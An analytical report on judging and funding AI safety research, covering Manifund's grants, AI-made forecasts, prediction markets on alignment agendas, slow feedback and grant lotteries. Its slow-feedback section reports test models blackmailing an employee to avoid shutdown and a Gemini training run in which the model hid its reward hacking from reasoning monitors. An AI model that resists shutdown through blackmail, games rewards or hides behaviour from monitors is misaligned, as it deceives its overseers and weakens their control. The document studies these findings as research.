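Manifund gives individual experts, called regrantors, their own budgets to spend on AI safety projects. In August 2026 it published a list of its most successful grants as part of a fundraising appeal. The biggest success was $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment in shares, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

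The regrantors were early to back a team that a much larger funder later wanted to support. This is some evidence of good judgment, but it is much weaker than it looks from the multiple.

Manifund chose its hits after seeing how its grants had turned out, and picked most of them using a ranking it had asked an AI model to make in hindsight. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the programme has made 331 grants to 201 projects. If each project had a 1% chance of spectacular success for reasons the regrantors couldn't foresee, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such success.

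The shareholding comparison is also flawed, because early investors' shares become more valuable when a start-up raises money at a higher price, whereas a research grant is a cost. If the research funded by the $160 million fails, the larger grant will have made the failure more expensive. Later funding is also only a proxy for research success, and the first grant may have helped to attract it. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, told Manifund that the public backing probably played a significant role in winning later grants.

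Before the $160 million, Richardson had already called the Timaeus grant a success in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. Richardson cited Timaeus's papers, talks at leading AI companies and support from other researchers, and concluded that the approach had proved worth pursuing. But Richardson admitted understanding the research only shallowly and described the whole review as "low-confidence hot takes". Richardson also praised a grant for a survey of the field, but one of the regrantors who had funded it was less impressed.

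Some of Manifund's other successes have better evidence behind them. Neuronpedia, which received $2,500, now provides interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. This adoption is harder to explain as funders copying each other, because the users had no part in the original decision. Manifund publishes every grant, with the regrantor's reasons for many of them, so an outsider could draw a random sample from 2023 and check how many of those projects achieved anything similar.

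### Forecasts that come due in 2028

Also in August 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied an AI forecaster to 18 open proposals in AI safety. The forecaster estimated each proposal's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining funding goal, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57.

The outcome is whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor takes a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's new work. Ordinary citations and social media attention don't count. FutureSearch then wrote a specific version of this outcome for each proposal.

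| Proposal | What has to happen | Nothing | Full amount | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (campaigning) | 250 members of parliament outside the US publicly back its campaign | 39% | 70% | $1 million |
| Standalone world-models (alignment research) | A recognised safety group adopts its published results | 21% | 34% | $200,000 |
| Understanding Trust (alignment theory) | Two safety groups adopt the research | 22% | 33% | $144,000 |
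| Transluce (AI oversight tools) | Two leading labs or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | 21% | 31% | $1.96 million |
| AI Safety Camp (research training) | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 26% | $50,000 |
| Timaeus (interpretability) | Two outside safety groups use or extend its new methods | 46% | 49% | $589,000 |

Most funders don't publish forecasts with deadlines, as FutureSearch does here. But these forecasts don't rank the proposals by value, and FutureSearch warns against reading them that way. Each proposal has a different criterion for success. AI Safety Camp gains more than six times as many percentage points per dollar as ControlAI, but two adopted outputs from a training programme may matter much more or much less than about 120 extra politicians.

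Uptake also misses research that is correct but ignored, work that takes longer than two and a half years, and useful negative results. It can also count popular mistakes as successes. FutureSearch excluded some proposals because they didn't fit the measure, including a community space and a project to raise public awareness.

FutureSearch ran a second AI system, Claude Code, on three of the proposals. Claude estimated ControlAI's chances without a donation at 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's forecaster, and another project's at 28%, compared with 11%. These gaps are about as large as the predicted effect of fully funding a typical proposal on the list. Claude had accepted some of ControlAI's own claims too readily, but for the other project it had found relevant evidence that the forecaster missed. A FutureSearch employee wrote the accompanying forum post and discloses the connection.

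If the forecasts are right and the donor gives nothing, about six of the 18 projects should succeed, but anything from three to nine would be unsurprising, so the results in 2028 will provide only a rough check. The predicted effect of a donation will be even harder to test, because each project's outcome will be observed at only one level of funding.

### Markets on whether an agenda will look good later

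A few people have set up prediction markets on whole alignment agendas. Most are on Manifold, where users mainly bet play money. A pseudonymous user, tailcalled, opened several that ask whether tailcalled will think that an agenda has achieved something important by 20 October 2026. These were the prices in June 2026:

| Agenda | Main idea | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state geometry | Find how a model internally represents its uncertainty about what produced its data | 24% | 24 |
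| Brain-like AGI | Work out how to align an AI that learns the way the brain does | 22% | 20 |
| Shard theory | Explain how training gives a system many separate, situation-dependent values | 14% | 22 |
| Natural abstractions | Find simple concepts that any learning system would arrive at | 13% | 31 |
| Infrabayesianism | Build a mathematical theory of learning in a world too complex to model exactly | 10% | 22 |

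Those prices imply traders expected about one of the five agendas to succeed. They date from four months before the deadline, so they are only forecasts.

Tailcalled makes the final decision, so the verdicts will mostly test whether traders understood tailcalled. In the description of the natural abstractions market, tailcalled expected to ask respected researchers for advice unless the answer was obvious, and named the agenda's founder as a possible adviser. One trader asked what would happen if the researchers moved on to something else. Tailcalled replied that pointing to a better direction would count as an achievement, but an unrelated change of course might not. In another comment, someone complained that adding money to the market hadn't led to much trading.

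Other markets have closed for reasons that had little to do with research. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* was about the team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The market would resolve to "no" if the team dissolved before producing a breakthrough, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, named after a prominent writer on AI risk, had a similar rule and closed the same way within days. People who bet on "no" were right, but they may have been predicting internal politics at OpenAI rather than the results of the research.

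A market that resolves on 1 January 2027 has clearer criteria. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* concerns the Alignment Research Center's attempt to formalise arguments that are convincing but fall short of proof, partly to help explain why an AI model behaves as it does. The market can resolve "yes" if the research produces a broadly applicable technique for detecting when a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way, or if Paul Christiano, who founded the center, publicly states that the research substantially advanced alignment. The price in September 2025 was 26%, but only five people had traded.

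## Whether slow feedback makes rankings of alignment agendas worse

The forecasts that come due in 2028 concern events an outsider can check, such as whether another safety group adopts a method. A funder who ranks alignment agendas usually cares more about whether the work will help people control AI systems far more capable than today's, which is much harder to observe. So how much slow feedback hurts a ranking depends on what reviewers are trying to predict.

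### Three prediction targets

Researchers can often find out within days or months whether a method works on today's models. At Anthropic, for example, one AI model puts another into scenarios such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave, while a third model judges the result. Jan Leike, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote a worried internal memo in 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and reward were cheating and deceiving. His *Alignment is not solved* reports that the models released that September scored much better than those from May, that November's did better still, and that his memo "didn't age well". The evidence reached him within a year, although he was judging his own forecast with a measure he calls very imperfect.

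It usually takes one to several years to learn whether other people will adopt a method. Adoption is also only a proxy for success.

For systems much more capable than people, feedback on which agendas work may come too late to use. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, that alignment methods will have to work on the first critical try. If they fail on a system that can overpower people, nobody will be left to correct the ranking. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares it to neural network research, where people used one kind of mathematical function for decades but could keep experimenting until a simple alternative, the ReLU, caught on.

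The next generation of models is an intermediate case. New models arrive every few months, so researchers can try this year's method on next year's system. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives this as a reason fewer people now expect that alignment must succeed the first time, though Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to iterate. If the problems change gradually, the long-term prediction becomes a series of short-term ones, each with its own feedback. But if new problems appear once models can fool the people testing them, a long run of good results may be little help in predicting the next one.

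### Why the rankings could be worse

Nobody has aligned a superhuman system, so there is no base rate for an agenda's chance of doing so. Agendas that are still running can't be counted as failures, because their outcomes are unknown. Even if five comparable agendas had finished and all had failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, since five failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time at that rate. A drug company can start from thousands of past projects, but if one alignment reviewer put an agenda's chance at 2% and another put it at 20%, no record of past agendas would show which was closer.

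Reviewers may also make the same mistakes. Alignment is a small field, and many of its researchers have probably read the same papers, worked in the same few places and relied on the same funders. In the earlier example of sixteen reviewers, if half of each reviewer's error were shared instead of a quarter, their average score would predict quality slightly less well than the average of two independent reviewers. However, Leike and Yudkowsky disagree about most of the questions in this section, so a panel with reviewers from both camps should share fewer mistakes than one drawn from a single laboratory.

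The most serious problem is that quick test results can mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put an AI in a fictional dilemma. In one, the AI learns from company emails that it will soon be shut down unless it blackmails an employee. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

Researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test in which it behaved well, but this only lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour there, but did not reduce it on separate audits covering other situations. Training on examples in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma did equally well on the test with one twenty-eighth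 as much data, and did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour.

A reviewer who saw only the test scores would have ranked the two methods about equal. Kutasov and colleagues call the first approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The audits exposed the difference without a long wait, so in this case the remedy was a second test that nobody had trained on, rather than more patience. Some of the results surprised the researchers themselves, which suggests that specialists can't reliably predict even short experiments. (Researchers do tend to write more about surprises than about results they expected.)

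Google's example is worse because the measure improved while the behaviour deteriorated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The run was small and produced no released model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

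If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Reviewers who learned from feedback like this would come to favour the wrong agendas.

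### Why they might be no worse

Alignment reviewers may be able to rank agendas well despite slow feedback, since the analysts in the Canadian inventor programme ranked ideas well with explicit criteria and little feedback. But those analysts saw hundreds of fairly similar ideas a year and could draw on what engineers and businesses had learned about products. Explicit criteria also help only if they are the right ones, and nobody can check the importance ratings in the O'Brien survey. The comparison is more convincing for small projects on current models, where people have at least seen many similar experiments succeed or fail.

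A better argument is that reviewers can find some flaws by reasoning, without waiting for results. For example, critics found a weakness in debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, without needing a superhuman AI. A dishonest debater can claim that a large number is prime. A quick statistical test may tell the honest debater that the claim is false without revealing any divisors to show the judge. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, Leike replies that the judge could learn how the test works and accept it as evidence. He adds that other tasks may not allow this, and that it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. Critics and supporters could therefore still reasonably disagree about whether to fund debate.

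Google's result was also predicted by reasoning. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have thoughts the detector can't read. This was a success for argument without feedback, but the warning was one of dozens on his list, most of them about much more powerful systems, so we can infer little from it about how many of the others are right.

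AI agents could shorten the wait for feedback by running experiments faster, and TasteVal suggests that they can also choose experiments efficiently. In Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, agents proposed and tested ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic cautions that its tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that it didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Faster experiments mostly help with predictions about today's models, because they can't test systems that don't exist yet. If agents try thousands of fixes against the same flawed test, they are also more likely to find one that improves only the score. AI agents may also bring more capable systems sooner, which would shorten the wait for long-term results but leave less time to use them.

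Slow feedback does little to explain poor predictions about today's models. In the studies of AI research ideas, results took months at most, yet experts still did little better than chance at predicting which ideas would work. Running an experiment is often easier than arguing about how to rank it.

### Is alignment research easier to evaluate than to produce?

If people can reliably tell good alignment research from bad once it is finished, reviewers can learn from each project without waiting for superhuman AI. Leike argues in his 2022 post that they can, because in many areas of life evaluating something is easier than producing it. Most people can tell who is winning a football match but can't play at that level, and it is easier to compare smartphones than to build a better one. He also cites the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept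 or reject papers, even though four reviews take about 12 hours in total and writing a paper takes at least 1,000.

The agreement between committees that Leike cites is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees deciding at random would have agreed on about 65% of papers. Leike also cites 94% agreement about which papers to choose for special presentations, but most of that agreement seems to be about papers neither committee chose, and random choices would have produced about the same figure.

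Leike's other argument is harder to answer. If evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it independently. Alignment research done by humans would then be in almost as much trouble as research done by AI.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one comes from a biased set of examples. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces it to NP, a class of mathematical problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, such as guessing a password. Other problems are easier to solve than to check. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. One reply is that a buyer can reject anything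 unclear and ask for a program simple enough to check. This works if the seller is honest, but less well if the seller is looking for a program that only seems simple.

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* makes the same point with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client knows too little to realise that the request is impossible or to judge any result. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the same position. Critics reply that companies successfully hire specialists whose work their managers couldn't do. But those companies usually find out later whether the bridge stands or the software runs, and long-term alignment research lacks that feedback.

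Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that any AI output powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complex for people to check. If so, people might easily evaluate modest results but fail to evaluate the ones that matter most. Leike replies that people only need to check the work of an AI about as good at alignment research as they are, rather than a complete solution for superintelligence. They can then let that AI help with the harder problems.

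Leike accepts several of the critics' points. He wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress, and that a malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code by manipulating the code's random numbers. In a post on X, Leike (2026) adds that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expect AI-produced research to contain errors that people miss, partly because training against human judgment leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Systems built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so several of them wouldn't give independent reviews.

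Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes a position between the two sides that seems right. It argues that experiments and formal proofs are relatively easy to evaluate, that conceptual research is much harder to evaluate, and that progress on the former might eventually help with the latter. An experimental agenda will therefore produce evidence about whether it works sooner than a conceptual one, so it will probably look better in any review of recent results even if it isn't more valuable.

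Even if Leike is right, his principle concerns finished work. Reviewers of agendas have to predict how work will turn out before it is done, and experts who rated proposals for AI research often changed their ratings after seeing the results.

### Which parts of a ranking should suffer most

Nobody has compared rankings of alignment agendas with long-term results, so the table is an inference from other fields.

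| Part of the ranking | Expected harm from slow feedback | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an agenda works on far more capable systems | Very large | Clinical investigators were overconfident about their own trials, even with base rates available |
| Order of agendas by long-term value | Large | Political experts had no advantage in forecasting border changes, though specialists did in forecasting nuclear proliferation |
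| Forecasts of adoption within a few years | Moderate | Open Philanthropy's staff made fairly well-calibrated predictions about grants, mostly about nearer and simpler events |
| Results on today's models | Small, but the rankings are weak anyway | Experts did little better than chance at predicting which AI research ideas would work |
| Spotting clear flaws | Smallest | Few of the inventions that the Canadian analysts advised against reached the market |

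Slow feedback should harm calibration most, because reviewers have neither outcomes nor a relevant base rate to correct their probabilities. It could do less harm to rankings of long-term agendas, as it did with the nuclear specialists' rankings, but AI changes much faster than what they were forecasting.

Flaws are the exception because a reviewer can give a specific reason why a method would fail, and others can check that reason now. The evidence is still mixed, since Li and Agha found no sign that NIH reviewers screened out weak projects among those that won funding. Obvious flaws may also be rare among agendas that experienced researchers have worked on for years. Reviewers will more often face a plausible objection whose importance depends on how future systems behave, so judging it requires a long-term prediction.

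## How to allocate money when the ranking is weak

A funder has to divide its budget even when nobody knows which objections to a project will matter. A weak ranking can still be worth using. How much it helps depends on how selective the funder is, how widely the projects differ in value and how much the ranking costs.

### What a weak ranking is worth

If scores and outcomes have a straight-line relationship, choosing by score instead of at random gives:

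expected gain = validity × mean standard score of the chosen projects

When review scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of projects score an average of 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores' validity (their correlation with outcomes) is 0.30, the outcomes of those projects average about 0.53 standard deviations above those of projects chosen at random. If the validity is 0.10, the gain is about 0.18. A funder that supports the top half gains much less, 0.24 and 0.08 respectively, because it rejects fewer projects.

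To compare these gains with the cost of review, suppose that the average project is worth what its grant costs and that the standard deviation of project value is half that amount. Funding the top 10% then adds value equal to 9% of the grant money at a validity of 0.10, and 26% at 0.30.

For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (2026), Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four British grant and fellowship schemes. Only 11% replied, so the figures are rough. The time spent on applications and reviews cost the equivalent of 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that cost. About 23% of applications succeeded. At a 10% success rate, the same costs per application would have come to 29% of the money awarded, with 26% for writing proposals and 3% for reviewing them.

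So even a validity of 0.10 pays for the reviewers' time in this example, but it doesn't pay for the proposals. A lottery among finished proposals saves only the smaller cost. (The writing isn't all waste, since 80% of applicants said it helped their thinking.)

Competition can also push applicants to spend more time on each proposal. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) uses a theoretical model to show that the effort wasted on proposals can rival the value of the research funded, especially when few proposals win. In the model, a partial lottery reduces this waste because applicants have to clear a lower bar, and clearing it earns them only a chance of a grant. The examples use invented numbers, so they don't establish how large the waste is in practice.

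Rare, large successes make a weak ranking more valuable. Suppose one project in 100 is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10. By the formula, a validity of 0.06 makes the top 10% worth about twice the average. But if reviewers mark down the unusual proposals that produce the big winners, they could rank ordinary projects well and still do worse than a lottery. A funder with only twenty grants couldn't tell whether its reviewers were doing better or worse than a lottery.

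### Lotteries near the funding line

The most cautious kind of lottery applies only to proposals that reviewers can't separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a way to identify them. Their statistical model splits each score into the proposal's quality, the reviewer's severity and noise, then estimates the probability that each proposal is better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is:

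expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each rival is better

If a proposal has two rivals, one with a 50% chance of being better and the other with a 20% chance, its expected rank is 1.7. The model also gives a range that has a 50% chance of containing the proposal's true rank. If that range includes the funding line, the proposal is a candidate for the lottery.

Heyard and colleagues tried this method on a 2020 round of fellowships for young researchers. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and had money for seven. The method would have funded the best five, rejected the worst five and chosen two of the remaining four by lottery. Three of the five panels would have needed no lottery, and only 4 of 32 awards would have been decided by one. In simulations with known true ranks, the method's squared error was 14% lower than that of ranking by average score.

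The number of proposals in the draw depends heavily on the width of the range. Heyard and colleagues used a 50% range, which they call a political choice to keep lotteries small. A 95% range would have sent more proposals into the draw.

Citation data also give a reason to keep the draw small. When Wang compared ways of choosing among rejected machine-learning papers, choosing by average score beat a lottery by 7 to 11 percentile points for later citations, depending on the number of extra places. But Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, so the result is evidence against wide lotteries more than against drawing lots among near-ties. The comparison also used average citations, so it doesn't show which method finds more of the rare successes.

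### Lotteries above a quality threshold

Many funders hold a lottery among a wider group of applications. Since 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small research grants of about £10,000 by lottery among all applications that pass a quality check. About 60% pass, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

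Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 after the British Academy switched to partial randomisation. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with the Academy's other fellowships over the same period and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. The share of applications from Asian and Asian British researchers rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Since both shares rose by six points, most of the change in awards probably came from the change in who applied. A drawback is that more people now write proposals for each grant.

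The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to learn about research results. Until it has them, it can't tell whether the lottery funds better or worse research than the old panels did.

Another British funder, the Natural Environment Research Council, funds its top-rated proposals outright and chooses among the next tier by lottery. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that the lottery had only a small, often not statistically significant, effect on gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps, because it can't correct bias in the ratings that determine which proposals enter it.

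### Lotteries before anyone writes a proposal

A German foundation for university teaching holds the draw before peer review, which saves much more of the applicants' time. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes the foundation's 2024 round, which had €50 million to award. The foundation received 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible. It drew 500 of these, received 461 full proposals from the winners and funded 152 after ordinary review.

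Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. The €13.1 million figure relies on applicants' guesses about whether they would have submitted a full proposal. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to about 47%, but this is a comparison with an earlier system that accepted applications first come, first served, not with ordinary peer review.

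One objection to drawing lots before review is that most of the best ideas never reach a reviewer, as Krach acknowledges in Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. The selection formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. Choosing 152 from 461 proposals gives a mean standard score of 1.1, while choosing 152 from all 5,792 would have given 2.3. The draw therefore lowers the expected outcome of the funded projects by about 0.12 standard deviations at a validity of 0.10, and by about 0.37 at a validity of 0.30.

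If projects vary as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of half their average value, that loss is worth about €3 million at a validity of 0.10 and €9 million at 0.30. The lottery saves about €9 million, so it is clearly worthwhile at 0.10 and roughly breaks even at 0.30. But citations to NIH grants have a standard deviation of about twice their average. If project values varied that much, the loss would be €12 million even at a validity of 0.10, which is more than the lottery saves. Drawing lots first therefore suits schemes whose projects have fairly similar value, and it is risky where a few projects matter far more than the rest.

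### Objections to drawing lots

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund a weak proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. Narrow lotteries like the Swiss one mostly avoid this, because they include only proposals that reviewers can't confidently place above or below the funding line.

According to an August 2026 report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the philosopher Baptiste Bedessem objects to lotteries because a project's value depends on the methods it builds on, the problems it answers and whether its field is ready to use the result. Reviewers can weigh these factors, but a random draw leaves them out. This is a good argument against holding the draw before review. It is weaker against a draw among proposals near the funding line, because reviewers have already used what they know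 and still can't tell which of them are better.

Funders also worry about their image. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, call politics a major barrier to lotteries because government agencies don't like to admit that peer review can't reliably rank applications. Applicants may mind lotteries less than agencies fear. In *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025), the British Academy's chief executive says rejected applicants now accept the result more readily. In the German scheme, 49.6% of applicants preferred the lottery and 47.8% preferred ordinary review.

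### Independent funders and small first grants

A lottery protects against small errors in a ranking. If the main worry is that a whole panel shares a blind spot, it is better to divide the money among several people or organisations that choose separately, roughly as Manifund's regrantors do. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of backing a certain unusual project. The chance that at least one backs it is 67% if they decide independently, but may be little more than 20% if all five rely on the same advisers.

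Letting each funder choose alone makes the ranking less accurate, because each loses the benefit of averaging. In the earlier example, each reviewer had a validity of 0.15, and the average of four had a validity of 0.24. If the four choose alone, the expected gain from funding the top 10% falls from 0.42 to 0.26 standard deviations. That loss is reasonable to accept where a few unusual projects could be worth more than all the others, but not for routine product improvements.

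Small first grants help when early results predict later ones better than proposals do. Suppose a funder has $10 million and 100 proposals that need $1 million each. It could fund the top ten outright, or it could give $100,000 to each of the top 40 and then spend the remaining $6 million on the six with the best early results. If proposal scores correlate with final results at 0.10 and early results correlate with them at 0.40, the ten projects funded outright would average 0.18 standard deviations above a random draw, and the six chosen on early results would average about 0.7 above it.

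But small first grants are worthwhile only if the six projects then funded produce more value than ten would have. If the standard deviation of project value is half the average, the six produce about 8 units of value and the ten about 11, where one unit is the value of an average project. If it is twice the average, the six produce about 14.4 and the ten about 13.5. (These figures count the small grants as worthless except for what they reveal.) Small first grants therefore make most sense when projects differ greatly in value and a cheap experiment can reveal some of the difference.

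### Records that can test the reviewers

None of these methods improves the ranking itself. To improve it, a funder needs to find out which reviewers can predict results, and it can start collecting that evidence in its next round.

1. Before the decision, each reviewer privately gives probabilities for several outcomes that an outsider could check by a fixed date. "The project will be influential" is useless for this. "By 31 December 2028, a team with no ties to the applicants will have reproduced the main result" is usable. Reviewers should give one probability in case the project gets the grant and another in case it doesn't.

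2. The funder follows a random sample of rejected projects. If about 20% of them succeed, a sample of 50 will usually put the figure within 11 percentage points of the truth.

3. It draws lots for a few grants near the funding line, so that a later gap between winners and losers shows what the money did.

4. When the dates arrive, someone who didn't make the forecasts decides what happened. The funder then compares each reviewer's Brier score with the score for stating the base rate, and checks whether projects with higher probabilities succeeded more often.

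The third step needs more grants than most funders expect. If a grant raises a project's chance of success from 20% to 40%, a funder needs about 80 winners and 80 losers for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Small funders would have to pool their results.

Testing reviewers also takes many forecasts. If *r* is the true correlation between a reviewer's forecasts and the outcomes, the number of resolved forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly:

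*n* = 8 / *r*²

| True correlation | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 800 |
| 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.30 | 90 |
| 0.40 | 50 |

These figures are for one reviewer. If a funder tests ten reviewers who have no skill, there is a 22% probability that at least one will look significantly better than chance. Using a stricter threshold to allow for ten tests raises the number of forecasts needed to detect a correlation of 0.30 from about 90 to about 150 per reviewer. Showing that a reviewer with a correlation of 0.30 is better than a colleague with 0.10 takes nearly 400 forecasts from each. Most funders should therefore test the panel's average forecast first and compare individuals much later.

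### A funder with twenty alignment agendas

With only twenty agendas, even first place in a weak ranking is little evidence that an agenda is more valuable than the others. If the ranking has a validity of 0.10, the agenda in first place has about a 55% chance of being more valuable than the one in tenth. At 0.30, the chance is 66%. Neither chance is high enough to justify giving the first agenda most of the money.

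Lotteries also have drawbacks at this scale. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, thinks they are most promising for small grants that are expensive to evaluate, and doubts that they suit large projects with few participants. Losing a draw could break up a team that took years to build. A funder could instead draw lots among individual projects within the agendas, where there are more candidates and each grant is smaller.

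Suppose a funder has $20 million and twenty agendas to consider. Reviewers first look for specific flaws, and the funder drops an agenda only if new reviewers, who haven't seen the first verdict, find the same flaw convincing. If the funder drops four agendas, the other sixteen could get $500,000 each. A year or two later, the remaining $12 million could fund six grants of $2 million each, four chosen on results and two drawn by lot from projects near the cutoff. The results should include tests that the agenda's researchers neither designed nor trained on, since scores on familiar tests can mislead. Conceptual agendas need a separate share of the money, or agendas that produce quick experiments will win the second round just because they have results to show sooner.

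The funder could ask five checkable questions about each of its twenty agendas every year, which gives 100 forecasts per reviewer. These are worth fewer than 100 independent forecasts, because an agenda that does well on one question will probably do well on others. If outcomes within an agenda correlate at 0.2 and a reviewer gives all of its questions similar probabilities, the 100 forecasts are worth about 56 independent ones. After five years, 500 forecasts are worth about 86, just about enough to detect a correlation of 0.30 between forecasts and outcomes. With twenty agendas, adding more questions can never raise the total above 100, which is too few to detect a true correlation of 0.10.

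Questions about separate projects, or questions shared with other funders, would help more than further questions about the same agendas. A good score would still show only that a reviewer can predict results over a year or two. The funder could reasonably give that reviewer more say over the second round of grants, but would have little reason to let them decide which agendas survive for the next decade.
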